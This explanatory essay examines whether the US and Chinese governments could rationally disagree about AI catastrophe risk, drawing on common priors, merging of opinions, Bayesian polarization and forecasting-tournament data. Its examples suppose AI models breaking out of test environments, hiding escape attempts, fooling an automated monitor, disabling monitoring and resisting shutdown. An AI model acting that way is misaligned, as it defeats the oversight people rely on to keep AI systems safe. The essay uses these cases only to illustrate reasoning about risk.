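Their example starts from the partitions in Aumann's four-state case, where A could tell {1, 2} from {3, 4} and B could tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. Suppose B also learns to recognise state 1, so its groups become {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. The states then form a chain, because A cannot tell 1 from 2, B cannot tell 2 from 3, and A cannot tell 3 from 4. Say A thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, B thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely, and A thinks state 3 is three times as likely as state 4. A common prior of 6/13, 3/13, 3/13 and 1/13 fits these beliefs. Some common prior would fit any other positive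 ratios too, because each link in the chain sets one ratio and no two links set the same one.

With the original partitions, B's group {1, 2, 3} also sets the ratio between states 1 and 2, which A has already set. A common prior exists only if the two ratios match.

Hellman and Samet call partitions "tight" when, as in the chain, nobody could learn more without adding to what is common knowledge. For two players whose states are all linked, the partitions are tight exactly when the total number of groups is one more than the number of states. The chain has five groups and four states, while the original partitions have only four groups.

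A model in which every type of A can meet every type of B is tight only in trivial cases. With ten types on each side, there are twenty groups and a hundred states. The governments' beliefs contain 180 free numbers, while a common prior has only 99. A common prior is therefore a severe restriction in the usual model of an AI race with private information.

A common prior is a severe restriction, but it can still hold. The genericity results imply that two governments would almost never share a prior by chance, so something would have to make their priors agree. For Aumann, that was rationality itself. Two governments could also have formed similar priors from the same textbooks or the same disasters, but those priors would match only to the extent that the governments had learned from the same things.

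### Where priors come from

A government can also have beliefs about where its own prior came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, used such beliefs in a new argument for common priors. The standard model cannot represent them because it treats every player's prior as common knowledge. Hanson embedded the standard model in a larger one, in which each state specifies both what the world is like and which priors the players have. A player's pre-prior is the set of probabilities he would assign to these larger states before learning which prior he would get.

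Hanson requires a player's prior and pre-prior to fit together. Suppose that A has prior P and B has prior P′. If A conditions its pre-prior, $q_A$, on this fact, the result must be A's actual prior:

$$q_A(H \mid A \text{ has } P,\ B \text{ has } P') = P(H)$$

If the two governments had received each other's priors, the same rule would give

$$q_A(H \mid A \text{ has } P',\ B \text{ has } P) = P'(H)$$

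If A believes that the danger from AI would have been just as likely in either case, the left-hand sides are equal, so P(H) must equal P′(H). A can have a different prior from B only if it thinks that swapping the priors would have coincided with a change in how dangerous AI is. More precisely, A must believe that its own prior carries information about the danger and that B's prior adds none once A's is known.

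Hanson's example is two astronomers who know the same data and disagree about whether the universe is finite. They cannot blame their disagreement on genes for optimism and pessimism, because the random inheritance of genes has nothing to do with the size of the universe. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson says each would have to believe that "my prior had special origins". He writes that if you learned someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change.

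The argument also applies to a government that learns where its optimism came from, although Hanson does not discuss governments. Suppose B's archives show that its founders pushed through a vast industrial programme against expert warnings. The programme succeeded, and every ministry has since trained its staff on the story. If it had failed, B would have started at 10 percent on AI, as A did, instead of 0.45 percent. B thinks success and failure were equally likely beforehand.

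To keep its prior and satisfy Hanson's condition, B must believe that the programme had about a 53 percent chance of succeeding if advanced AI is controllable and about a 4 percent chance if it is not. It is hard to see how the success of a programme that ended decades before anyone built such systems could depend on whether they are controllable. If B accepts that the two are unrelated, it should have the same prior whether the programme succeeded or failed, so it cannot stay at 0.45 percent just because the programme succeeded.

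B could reply that it learned from the programme that experts exaggerate the dangers of large projects. But then the programme is evidence, so A can read the same archives and the two governments can argue about how much one success proves. Hanson makes the same point about culture. If some children are better at extracting information from what their culture passes on, they have different information, which does not justify different priors.

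A has to pass the same test. Its worry may come from an invasion or a reactor accident that could easily have happened to B instead. Neither government can work out from Hanson's argument how far to adjust its prior, because he allows their pre-priors to differ as well.

B can use a pre-prior without imagining a time before it had beliefs, though the pre-prior may seem even more fictional than the prior stage that Gul attacked, and Hanson himself calls these beliefs counterfactual. B can ask whether it now thinks AI would be more dangerous if its industrial programme had failed. If the answer is no, the programme's success is a poor reason for confidence.

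A second objection is that every prior comes from some process nobody chose, so if that discredited a prior, no one could believe anything. But Hanson objects only to variation between people, and allows priors to depend on attitudes that are average for the whole human species. Both governments' priors could therefore reflect what American and Chinese history have in common, but not the accidents that separate them.

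The two governments might also dispute the origins of their priors, as Hanson's title suggests. An American official may think that a free press and open debate correct errors, and a Chinese official may think that engineers who plan for decades see further than politicians who face elections. Each could then believe that its own system produces more accurate judgments, and unequal priors would satisfy the condition. To be reasonable, though, such a belief would need support from each system's record of judging new technologies, which is evidence that both sides can study.

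### Does one body of evidence allow only one belief?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether two people with the same evidence can take different attitudes to a claim and both be fully rational. Lederman discusses the Uniqueness Thesis, taken from the philosopher Roger White, which rules this out. Permissivists reject the thesis. In its Bayesian version, there is one correct prior, and every fully rational person's probabilities come from updating it on that person's evidence. This is stronger than the Harsanyi doctrine, since two people could share a prior that was not the correct one.

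Scientists who have debated each other for decades, and jurors who have sat through the same long trial, seem to be counterexamples to uniqueness, because they know each other's opinions and still disagree. Lederman argues against calling them irrational, because if people like these are not rational, it is unclear who is. He instead defends uniqueness with cases in which people who share a prior openly disagree because they lack common knowledge that they share it.

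If B accepts permissivism and admits that the evidence permits A's 10 percent as well as its own 0.45, it cannot cite the evidence as its reason for preferring its own estimate. A permissivist can answer that B has to start somewhere, and that moving to 10 percent would be no better grounded. That answer shows that B is not irrational, but it gives B no reason to think that A is wrong. B may therefore keep its estimate, but it should not dismiss A's as alarmism.

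Uniqueness might hold in some fields and not in others. Lederman describes a moderate version that applies only to particular groups and subjects, such as scientists who trained in the same way and work on the same problems. American and Chinese nuclear engineers probably nearly share a prior about whether a pressure vessel will crack. Machine learning researchers in the two countries may share one about whether a training run will be stable. Neither group's training includes a standard way to estimate the chance that humanity loses control of a system more capable than itself.

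Another version of the thesis, which Lederman mentions in a footnote, replaces the single probability with a set. The evidence on AI might support only a range for the probability of catastrophe, such as 1 to 20 percent, in which case both governments should adopt the whole range. They could still act differently. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each government, and holding back a loss of 5. A government that prepares for the worst case uses 20 percent, expects to lose 20 by racing, and holds back. One that goes by the best case uses 1 percent, expects to lose 1, and races. An observer who assumed each government had a single probability would conclude that they had different priors, when they only handled the same uncertainty differently.

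### Which past cases count

Many of the examples in this literature have an obvious way to assign probabilities. In Aumann's coin example, both people start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and nobody disputes what counts as a toss. But an AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no frequency to start from. There is also no agreed reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to AI to serve as a guide.

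The choice of class can account for the whole difference between the two governments. Suppose both use the rule that follows from Aumann's uniform prior, under which the probability of a disaster in the next case is 1/(n + 2) if there were none in n past cases. A accepts only eight earlier technologies as comparable, because they could spread or act without an operator. None of them caused a global disaster, so A's estimate is 1/10. B counts 220 major technologies of every kind, also without a global disaster, and gets 1/222, or about 0.45 percent. (Both counts are invented.) The governments agree on the historical facts and the formula, and disagree only about which technologies resemble AI.

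Someone who believes in uniqueness may be right that one of these lists is better supported than the other. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system can copy itself, which is surely relevant. But the same reasoning would also exclude some of A's eight cases, and if it excluded all of them, the formula would give 1/2. Nobody has a rule for where to stop that both governments would have to accept.

Savage often pointed out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. This helps when observations are plentiful, but whether tests and accidents short of a catastrophe can also bring the governments' conclusions together is a separate question. Until they do, the case for a common prior about AI catastrophe rests on Aumann's principle alone. The principle gives the governments a reason to defend their choice of cases to each other, but it does not determine which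 cases they should choose.

Hanson's test can expose bad reasons for choosing a class. If B counts 220 technologies because its analysts have thought about what makes a technology hard to control, A can dispute their reasoning. But if the figure comes from a list that B's planning ministry has always kept, B should give it much less weight. Some difference would probably remain after both governments discarded their bad reasons, but it would be smaller, and two reasonable governments could have it.

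### Does a government have a prior?

So far, we have treated each government as a single person with one set of probabilities. In Savage's theory, a person whose choices obey the axioms has a probability distribution, which an observer can work out from those choices. Governments' choices often violate the axioms. Imagine that B's treasury thinks the risk of a catastrophe costing 100 is 1 percent, while its science ministry thinks it is 20 percent. The treasury refuses to pay 2 for a safeguard that would remove the risk. In another budget, the science ministry pays 15 for a different safeguard with the same effect. No single probability fits both decisions, because the first implies a risk below 2 percent and the second a risk of at least 15 percent.

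The usual argument against such inconsistency in a person is that others could exploit him. Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, points out that the same argument applies to any group that does not behave like a single rational mind, but exploitation of groups does not seem to be much of a concern. A government, for example, can carry on for decades while wasting money in this way.

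Averaging the factions' estimates does not produce a Bayesian government either. If the treasury's estimate is 1 percent and the science ministry's is 20, the average is 10.5 percent. If a test then multiplies everyone's odds by 4, the treasury moves to about 4 percent and the science ministry to 50, which raises the average to about 27. A single Bayesian who started at 10.5 percent would have moved to about 32. It would look to A's intelligence analysts as if B were underreacting to the evidence, even though both of its ministries had updated correctly. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would avoid this problem, but cabinets do not settle their disputes that way. A minister's influence depends on budgets, alliances and access to the leader, and it may change at the same time as the evidence.

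Changes of leadership add a further difficulty. For one person with a perfect memory, having the same prior at different times amounts to updating by Bayes' rule, which Bonanno and Nehring note that theorists commonly accept as highly plausible. They add that without perfect recall, there is no well-defined prior to update. Governments forget a great deal because officials retire, new leaders distrust their predecessors' assessments, and old files go unread. Bonanno and Nehring suggest treating a forgetful person's earlier and later selves like two people and checking whether they agree. By that standard, a new administration that reads the old files and rejects their estimate openly disagrees with the state's earlier self.

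When a small, stable group controls AI policy and makes consistent decisions, it can still make sense to call that group's starting probabilities the government's prior. Where no such group exists, a modeller could extend Selten's method, in which every possible type is a separate player, and give each faction or administration its own beliefs. A model with four or five such players would be harder to solve, but unlike a model of two unified powers, it would allow for changes of leadership. After an election or a party congress, A may find that B's starting point has moved from 0.45 percent to 10 percent, although neither side has seen a new test.

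## Does shared evidence bring estimates together?

Two governments that start from different priors can end up with nearly the same estimate if they see enough of the same evidence and agree on what it means. Savage made this argument in 1954. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe it as the typical justification for the common-prior assumption, since people who have watched the same world for long enough should have similar beliefs. If this holds for AI, a difference in priors is only a temporary problem.

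Suppose government A assigns a 20 percent probability to H, the hypothesis that racing is dangerous, and government B assigns it 1 percent. Every quarter, both governments learn whether any laboratory has reported a serious incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Both think the chance of a reported incident in a given quarter is 80 percent if H is true and 20 percent if it is false. A quarter with an incident therefore multiplies each government's odds on H by 4, and a quarter without one divides them by 4.

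| Incidents in a row | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| 2 | 80% | 14% | 66 |
| 3 | 94% | 39% | 55 |
| 4 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

Both governments' estimates are moving toward the same answer, but the gap between them more than triples before it closes. After two incidents, an observer might think the evidence was driving them apart. A's odds are about 25 times B's in every row. The estimates converge only because both odds become so large that a factor of 25 hardly changes the probability.

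After k incidents and q quiet quarters, each government's odds O satisfy

$$\log O = \log O_{\text{prior}} + (k - q)\log 4$$

The first term differs between A and B but never changes, while the second is the same for both and keeps growing in size. If racing is dangerous, k − q rises by 0.6 per quarter on average, so about three years of reports would take B from 1 percent to above 99 percent. If racing is safe, k − q falls at the same rate and both estimates approach zero.

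This argument has three conditions. B must give H some positive probability, because evidence cannot change an estimate of exactly zero. The evidence must keep coming. And the governments must agree on the likelihoods, or at least on whether an incident supports H or counts against it.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which does not require the evidence to consist of independent repetitions of the same kind of event. The two governments may hold any probabilities over the whole future course of events, as long as they assign probability zero to the same events. Each is then certain, with probability 1, that the largest gap between their probabilities, over all future events, will shrink to zero. The statistician Giovanni Parmigiani, in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), sums up the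 condition by saying that the agents must be "not too opinionated".

Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One starts by giving heads a probability of 11 percent, and the other 89 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one point apart, but they still differ by 23 points on some questions about the coin's long-run behaviour, such as whether the share of heads will stay above a certain figure. By the lecture's approximation, narrowing that gap to 5 points would take about 14,000 tosses.

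The condition about ruling things out is also stronger than it seems. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality does not require it. When only a few outcomes are possible, an open-minded person can give each one a positive probability. But with an endless stream of data, everyone has to give some events probability zero, and two reasonable people may choose different ones.

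Suppose B's analysts, thinking of aircraft and reactors, are certain that the share of quarters with incidents will eventually fall to zero as engineers learn from accidents. They don't know when, so they consider every finite record possible. A gives this outcome a 70 percent probability and agrees with B about how it would unfold, but gives a 30 percent probability to the share never falling to zero. A theorem that Nielsen and Stewart call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law then implies that A must expect a 70 percent chance that their beliefs will merge and a 30 percent chance that they will end up as far apart as possible. In the second case, A becomes nearly sure that incidents will never die out, while B remains certain that they will. No finite number of incidents can prove B wrong, because the decline may not have started yet.

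### When an incident is good news

B might accept every incident report and become less worried. Its analysts could argue that laboratories catch and report breakouts when their monitoring works, and that in a dangerous world, models would hide their attempts and fewer reports would appear. They therefore put the probability of an incident in any given quarter at 0.4 if racing is dangerous and 0.6 if it is not. Each incident now multiplies B's odds that racing is dangerous by two thirds. After three incidents, B's estimate is 0.3 percent and A's is 94 percent. Three more incidents lower B's estimate to below 0.1 percent.

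Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence raises the higher of two Bayesians' estimates and lowers the other exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the Bayesian with the higher estimate and below 1 for the other. In this example, the ratios are 4 and 2/3. The theorem also applies to a long record, because any finite series of reports can count as a single piece of evidence.

Psychologists long treated such behaviour as a sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment recounted by Nielsen and Stewart, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups came away with stronger views. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that this contrasted with any normative strategy imaginable. But Jern, Chang and Kemp (2009), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, found in simulations that polarization was "relatively common"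 among the Bayesian models they considered. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), they worked out which relationships between hypotheses and data should lead people with opposing beliefs to strengthen those beliefs, and which should lead both to weaken them. These results show that polarization can be rational, so A cannot establish that B is biased from the direction in which B moved alone.

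A can check whether B's reading is consistent, though. If incidents lower B's estimate, quiet quarters must raise it. With likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.6, an incident lowers the estimate from 1 percent to about 0.7, and a quiet quarter raises it to about 1.5. The two figures average to the original 1 percent when weighted by how likely B thinks each outcome is. If B's officials call an incident proof of good monitoring and also call a quiet quarter proof that nothing is wrong, no likelihoods can make their reading consistent with Bayes' rule.

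In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst questions whether this check is always fair. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person's current opinion must match the average of the opinions they expect to hold later, so they cannot rationally predict which way their opinion will drift. Dorst argues that they can when their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. A transcript in which a model seems to test the limits of its environment might well be ambiguous in this sense. Ambiguity would be a much weaker defence of predictable drift if the evidence were a verdict of "breakout" or "no breakout" under rules that both governments had agreed on.

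Shared evidence can even separate governments that initially agree. Nielsen and Stewart give a coin-toss example that can be adapted to AI. Governments A and B both think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an automated monitor is equally likely to pass or fail it. B is 90 percent sure that the monitor's verdict is right. A is 90 percent sure that the model has learned to fool the monitor, so that the verdict is the reverse of the truth. Each thinks the verdict is as likely to be right if it is a pass as if it is a fail. If the monitor passes the model, B's probability that it is safe rises to 90 percent and A's falls to 10 percent. If the monitor fails it, the figures are reversed. Both governments know before the test that either result will leave them 80 percentage points apart.

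In both examples, the governments disagree about the source of the evidence as well as about the danger. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) finds that agents who are uncertain, and disagree, about the bias in public signals can readily polarise and go on disagreeing. Much of the public evidence about AI comes from laboratories that compete with one another and from organisations that want development to slow down. A may suspect the laboratories of leaving things out, while B suspects the organisations of exaggerating. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians toward opposite extremes on every issue while each person's views become more consistent across issues. Washington and Beijing could therefore come to disagree more about both the danger and each other's motives.

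### Doubts about what incidents mean

So far, each government has been sure of its own likelihoods. Suppose instead that both accept the original figures of 80 and 20 percent, but each sees a 10 percent chance that incident reports are uninformative. Laboratories might now monitor so closely, for example, that there would be a report in 80 percent of quarters whether or not racing is dangerous.

After three incidents, A's estimate is 69 percent and B's is 8 percent. If incidents continue to occur in 80 percent of quarters indefinitely, A's estimate approaches 71 percent and B's approaches 9 percent. The governments share the same evidence, likelihoods and doubt, but they never agree, because either danger or close monitoring could explain a high rate of incidents, and more reports cannot distinguish the two. The reports can raise the odds at most tenfold in total, which is not enough to overcome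 the difference in priors.

A and B also come to doubt the reports at different rates. After the three incidents, B's probability that the reports mean nothing has risen from 10 to 81 percent, while A's has risen only to 34. This follows from Bayes' rule, since someone who thinks danger unlikely has more reason to look for another explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues see the same pattern among economists, who are more likely to question the data behind a finding they did not expect. To A, however, it will look as if B is making excuses.

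They also describe inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will suspect their instruments. Similarly, a government that received reports that every model from every laboratory had tried to escape might doubt the reports.

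In the general model of Acemoglu and colleagues, two people see an endless public series of signals and are unsure how often each signal occurs under each hypothesis. Let ρ be the long-run share of quarters with an incident. Government i has a density $f^i_H(\rho)$ for this share if H is true and another, $f^i_{\text{not }H}(\rho)$, if it is false. With unlimited data, both governments learn ρ exactly, and the odds that i gives to H become

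$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{f^i_H(\rho)}{f^i_{\text{not }H}(\rho)}$$

In Savage's case, each hypothesis allows only one value of ρ, so seeing that value shows which hypothesis is true. If every value is possible under both hypotheses, the ratio is always finite. The governments then agree about how often incidents will happen in future, but except in special cases, they never fully agree about H.

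In the earlier example, a doubt of 0.1 percent instead of 10 would lead to only a small disagreement, with A ending above 99 percent and B at 91. The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues is that small doubts do not guarantee small disagreements. No matter how close to certain two people are about what the signals mean, their remaining doubt can leave their final beliefs far apart, and both can be nearly certain in advance that this will happen.

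For example, suppose A is 99 percent sure that the reports are informative and that ρ will be within half a percentage point of 80 percent if racing is dangerous, or within half a point of 20 percent if it is safe. B is equally sure, but its figures are 78 and 22 percent. Each assigns the remaining 1 percent to the reports being uninformative, in which case every value of ρ is equally likely.

If the share is 80 percent, A's odds rise by a factor of about 9,900 and A becomes almost certain of the danger. B believes that informative reports could not produce such a share. It is left with the 1 percent chance it gave to the reports being uninformative, so it disregards them and returns to its prior of 1 percent for the danger. If the share is 78 percent, B learns the truth and A goes back to 20 percent. Each government is about 99 percent sure beforehand that it will learn the truth and the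 other will not.

This example depends on B's confidence collapsing as soon as the share is slightly outside its range. With smoother beliefs, the result depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall off for shares further from the one they expect. If they fall off fast, as in a normal distribution, small doubts lead to small disagreements, but if the distribution has fat tails, like a Pareto distribution, a disagreement remains even as the doubts shrink toward zero. Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure how uncertain they should be, which seems to describe anyone judging a technology without a track record.

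How much disagreement remains depends on how far apart the expected shares are. In the paper's Pareto case with a tail exponent of 2, if two governments both start at 50 percent and expect shares of 80 and 60 percent, each believes they will end up 20 points apart. If they expect 80 and 78 percent, each believes they will end up only about a tenth of a point apart.

Lasting disagreement from tiny doubts can also take a very long time to appear. It would take well over a thousand quarters to tell a share of 78 percent from one of 80. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs are close for a long middle period. In one of their calculations, for people who know the likelihoods to about three decimal places, expected disagreement first falls and starts growing rapidly only after about 30 observations, or more than seven years of quarterly reports.

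Large doubts are therefore a much bigger obstacle to agreement between the two governments than tiny ones. A 10 percent doubt about what incidents mean is hardly excessive, but it keeps their estimates 60 points apart after three reports.

### A catastrophe happens once

AI catastrophe, which none of these theorems addresses, fits their conditions poorly. Savage's argument requires many observations of events whose probabilities depend on which hypothesis is true. The most informative event would be the catastrophe itself, which would settle the question too late for either government to use the answer and might destroy both governments.

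The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that racing is safe. Suppose racing is either safe or carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and that A puts the probability that it is dangerous at 20 percent and B at 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower A's estimate to 13 percent and B's to 0.6 percent. A would still have good reason to hold back, and B could point to the ten years without a catastrophe.

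Near-misses are more frequent than disasters, but they support both sides. If a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers shut it down within an hour, A can reasonably point to the breakout and B to the shutdown. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many systems are running and how closely people watch them, so it could double in a year without any change in the danger.

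The governments could also agree about near-misses without agreeing about the catastrophe. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) introduces a weaker kind of merging that covers only near-term forecasts. Two governments that merged this way would make almost the same forecast for next quarter's incidents but could still disagree about whether a run of contained incidents will end in one that nobody can contain. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about economic policy. People want to know what a particular policy will do when the government adopts it, and they can't learn that by agreeing on how often studies of similar policies find an effect.

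AI systems also change before much evidence about them has accumulated, so an incident with one generation of models is only partly evidence about the next. Suppose each generation produces one incident, which multiplies the odds by 4, and both governments halve the weight of all earlier evidence whenever a new generation arrives. The latest incident then counts for a factor of 4, the one before for 2, the one before that for the square root of 2, and so on, so the product never exceeds 16. However many incidents occurred, A's estimate would not rise above 80 percent or B's above 14 percent. If B discounted old evidence more heavily than A, perhaps because it had more faith in the newest safety methods, the gap would be wider.

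### Evidence both sides could accept

Evidence is most likely to bring the two governments' estimates together if they agree on its likelihoods before they see it. Before a test, each could write down how probable it thinks each result is if racing is dangerous and if it is safe. This would at least reveal a disagreement like the one over good monitoring before an incident happens. B would then have to commit in advance to being alarmed if no incident is reported.

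The two governments could also measure some likelihoods instead of guessing them. Suppose engineers from both countries build a hundred systems together and plant a hidden flaw in fifty of them, such as a tendency to disable monitoring. A team that does not know which systems are flawed then tests them all. If the test flags 40 of the flawed systems and 10 of the sound ones, both governments have seen that a flag is four times as likely when the flaw is present. They could also measure how often incidents are reported by staging breakouts without warning and counting how many reach the public record. If that share rose from 30 to 60 percent in a year, both would know that a doubling of reported incidents could come from better reporting alone and was no reason for alarm.

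Such measurements apply only to the flaws the engineers planted. A flaw that arises on its own in training may be harder to find than a planted one, and a more capable system may hide it better. A would probably raise this objection if the result were good, and B might call the planted flaws unrealistic if it were bad. They would also need to settle these points before the test.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that when forecasters have incentive problems, a test can reject their opinions only in settings where data produce consensus among Bayesians. Rival governments have such problems because they can gain by overstating or understating the danger. If the result carries over to them, a government can expose its rival's dishonest estimate by checking it against the record only if the record would also have led two honest governments to agree.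 This is another reason to prefer questions that data can settle.

The source of the gap determines how far agreed evidence would narrow it. Suppose both governments break the risk into three parts: the chance that advanced systems try to escape control, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and the chance that nobody can contain a system that monitoring has missed. A's estimates are 50, 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 20 percent. B's are 50, 4 and 50 percent, which multiply to 1 percent. They disagree only about monitoring. If a long series of joint tests convinced both that monitoring misses 20 percent of attempts, both would estimate the risk at 5 percent.

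But suppose they agree that monitoring misses half of all attempts and disagree about containment. A expects it to fail 80 percent of the time, and B expects 4 percent. The estimates are again 20 percent and 1 percent. The same tests would lower A's estimate to 8 percent and B's to 0.4 percent, so A's would still be twenty times B's. The governments would have to let an advanced system escape to find out whether anyone could contain it.

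## Do estimates of AI catastrophe in fact stay apart?

Forecasters and AI experts who disagree about AI catastrophe have stayed far apart after months of discussion. It is harder to tell whether the US and Chinese governments disagree in the same way, because neither appears to have published a probability.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to an experiment. For the project, which ran in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The eleven "skeptics" were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

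Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Losing control of AI could do enormous damage to both the United States and China without coming close to meeting that definition.

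### Eight weeks of argument

The project removed several ordinary obstacles to agreement. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments closely matched the other side's own list.

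| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the skeptical group's at the start and about 210 times at the end. The odds of two governments with estimates of 20 percent and 1 percent differ by a factor of only about 25.

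Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which grew that spring after GPT-4's release. Only one cited what sounds like a skeptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their estimates, and four lowered them.

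The factor of 210 is weak evidence of how much forecasters in general disagree, because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The skeptics came from a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022. In that tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Those odds differ by a factor of about 8.

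But people in the larger tournament failed to agree too. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### What events by 2030 could settle

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each of the 33, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and what they would then think the risk of catastrophe was.

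The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair with one member from each group was 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to reduce the gap to 21.5 points on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were. A concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent sees a one-in-five chance that the answer to a question will be yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. A skeptic at 1 percent might have a different question, also with a one-in-five chance of a yes. A yes would raise that estimate to 3.4 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.4 percent. In both cases,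 the more likely answer leaves the person's view of the danger much as it was.

Skeptics had to expect their estimates to change little, because a Bayesian's current estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently assign more than a 10 percent chance to moving above 1 percent.

The same rule applies to governments. If B puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, it must think there is at most a 5 percent chance that evidence will raise its estimate to A's 20 percent. But A can consistently think there is up to an 81 percent chance that evidence will lower its own estimate to 1 percent. Both governments could therefore expect that if they ever agree, it will be because A has become less worried. B would take an offer to "wait and see what the tests show" as an offer to wait for that to happen.

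These results do not rule out the two groups' estimates converging by 2030. The organisers did not ask how people would react to several surprising answers at once, and the project may have missed the most informative questions. Of the questions it did include, those most informative to the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Those most informative to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

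The groups could also interpret the same answer differently. If they learned only that an AI system had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless incident that fit the question's wording. Two governments would have to describe an event in enough detail that both imagined the same thing before asking whether it would change their minds.

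### When and how bad

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question. The last column below compares the two groups' odds.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 210 |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

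In the last row, severe harm includes extinction, a large fall in population and very low human well-being. The two groups nearly agreed that such harm might well happen eventually. Both also thought AI would probably outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

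Two governments could therefore appear to disagree because they have different periods or disasters in mind. If one reports a 1 percent risk over ten years and the other a 20 percent risk over a century, they may have the same beliefs. The two groups in the project used the same definition and date for the main question, so their 20-point gap was a real disagreement.

A single probability can also hide how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possible stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, and recommends reporting "Belief" and "Plausibility" instead of one probability. Two people with the same information about the die could report 1/6 and 4/6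 if one counted only the known star and the other counted all the possible ones too. Some of the gap in AI forecasts could arise in the same way, although this would be hard to check from the medians alone.

### Priors or something else

The participants' reasons for disagreeing look a lot like different priors. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups disagree about which past cases resemble AI and what counts as evidence, and a prior includes both judgments.

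But the project could not isolate priors from other influences on opinion. Someone who has worked for years on AI safety has seen many methods fail, and a superforecaster has seen many confident predictions of upheaval turn out wrong. Neither can convey all of this experience in eight weeks, even to someone who fully understands the argument, so some of the gap may come from private information.

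The participants may also not have reasoned as Bayesians. Karger and colleagues think the lack of agreement in the 2022 tournament is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This group also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Without common knowledge of one another's estimates, even a shared prior would not have guaranteed agreement.

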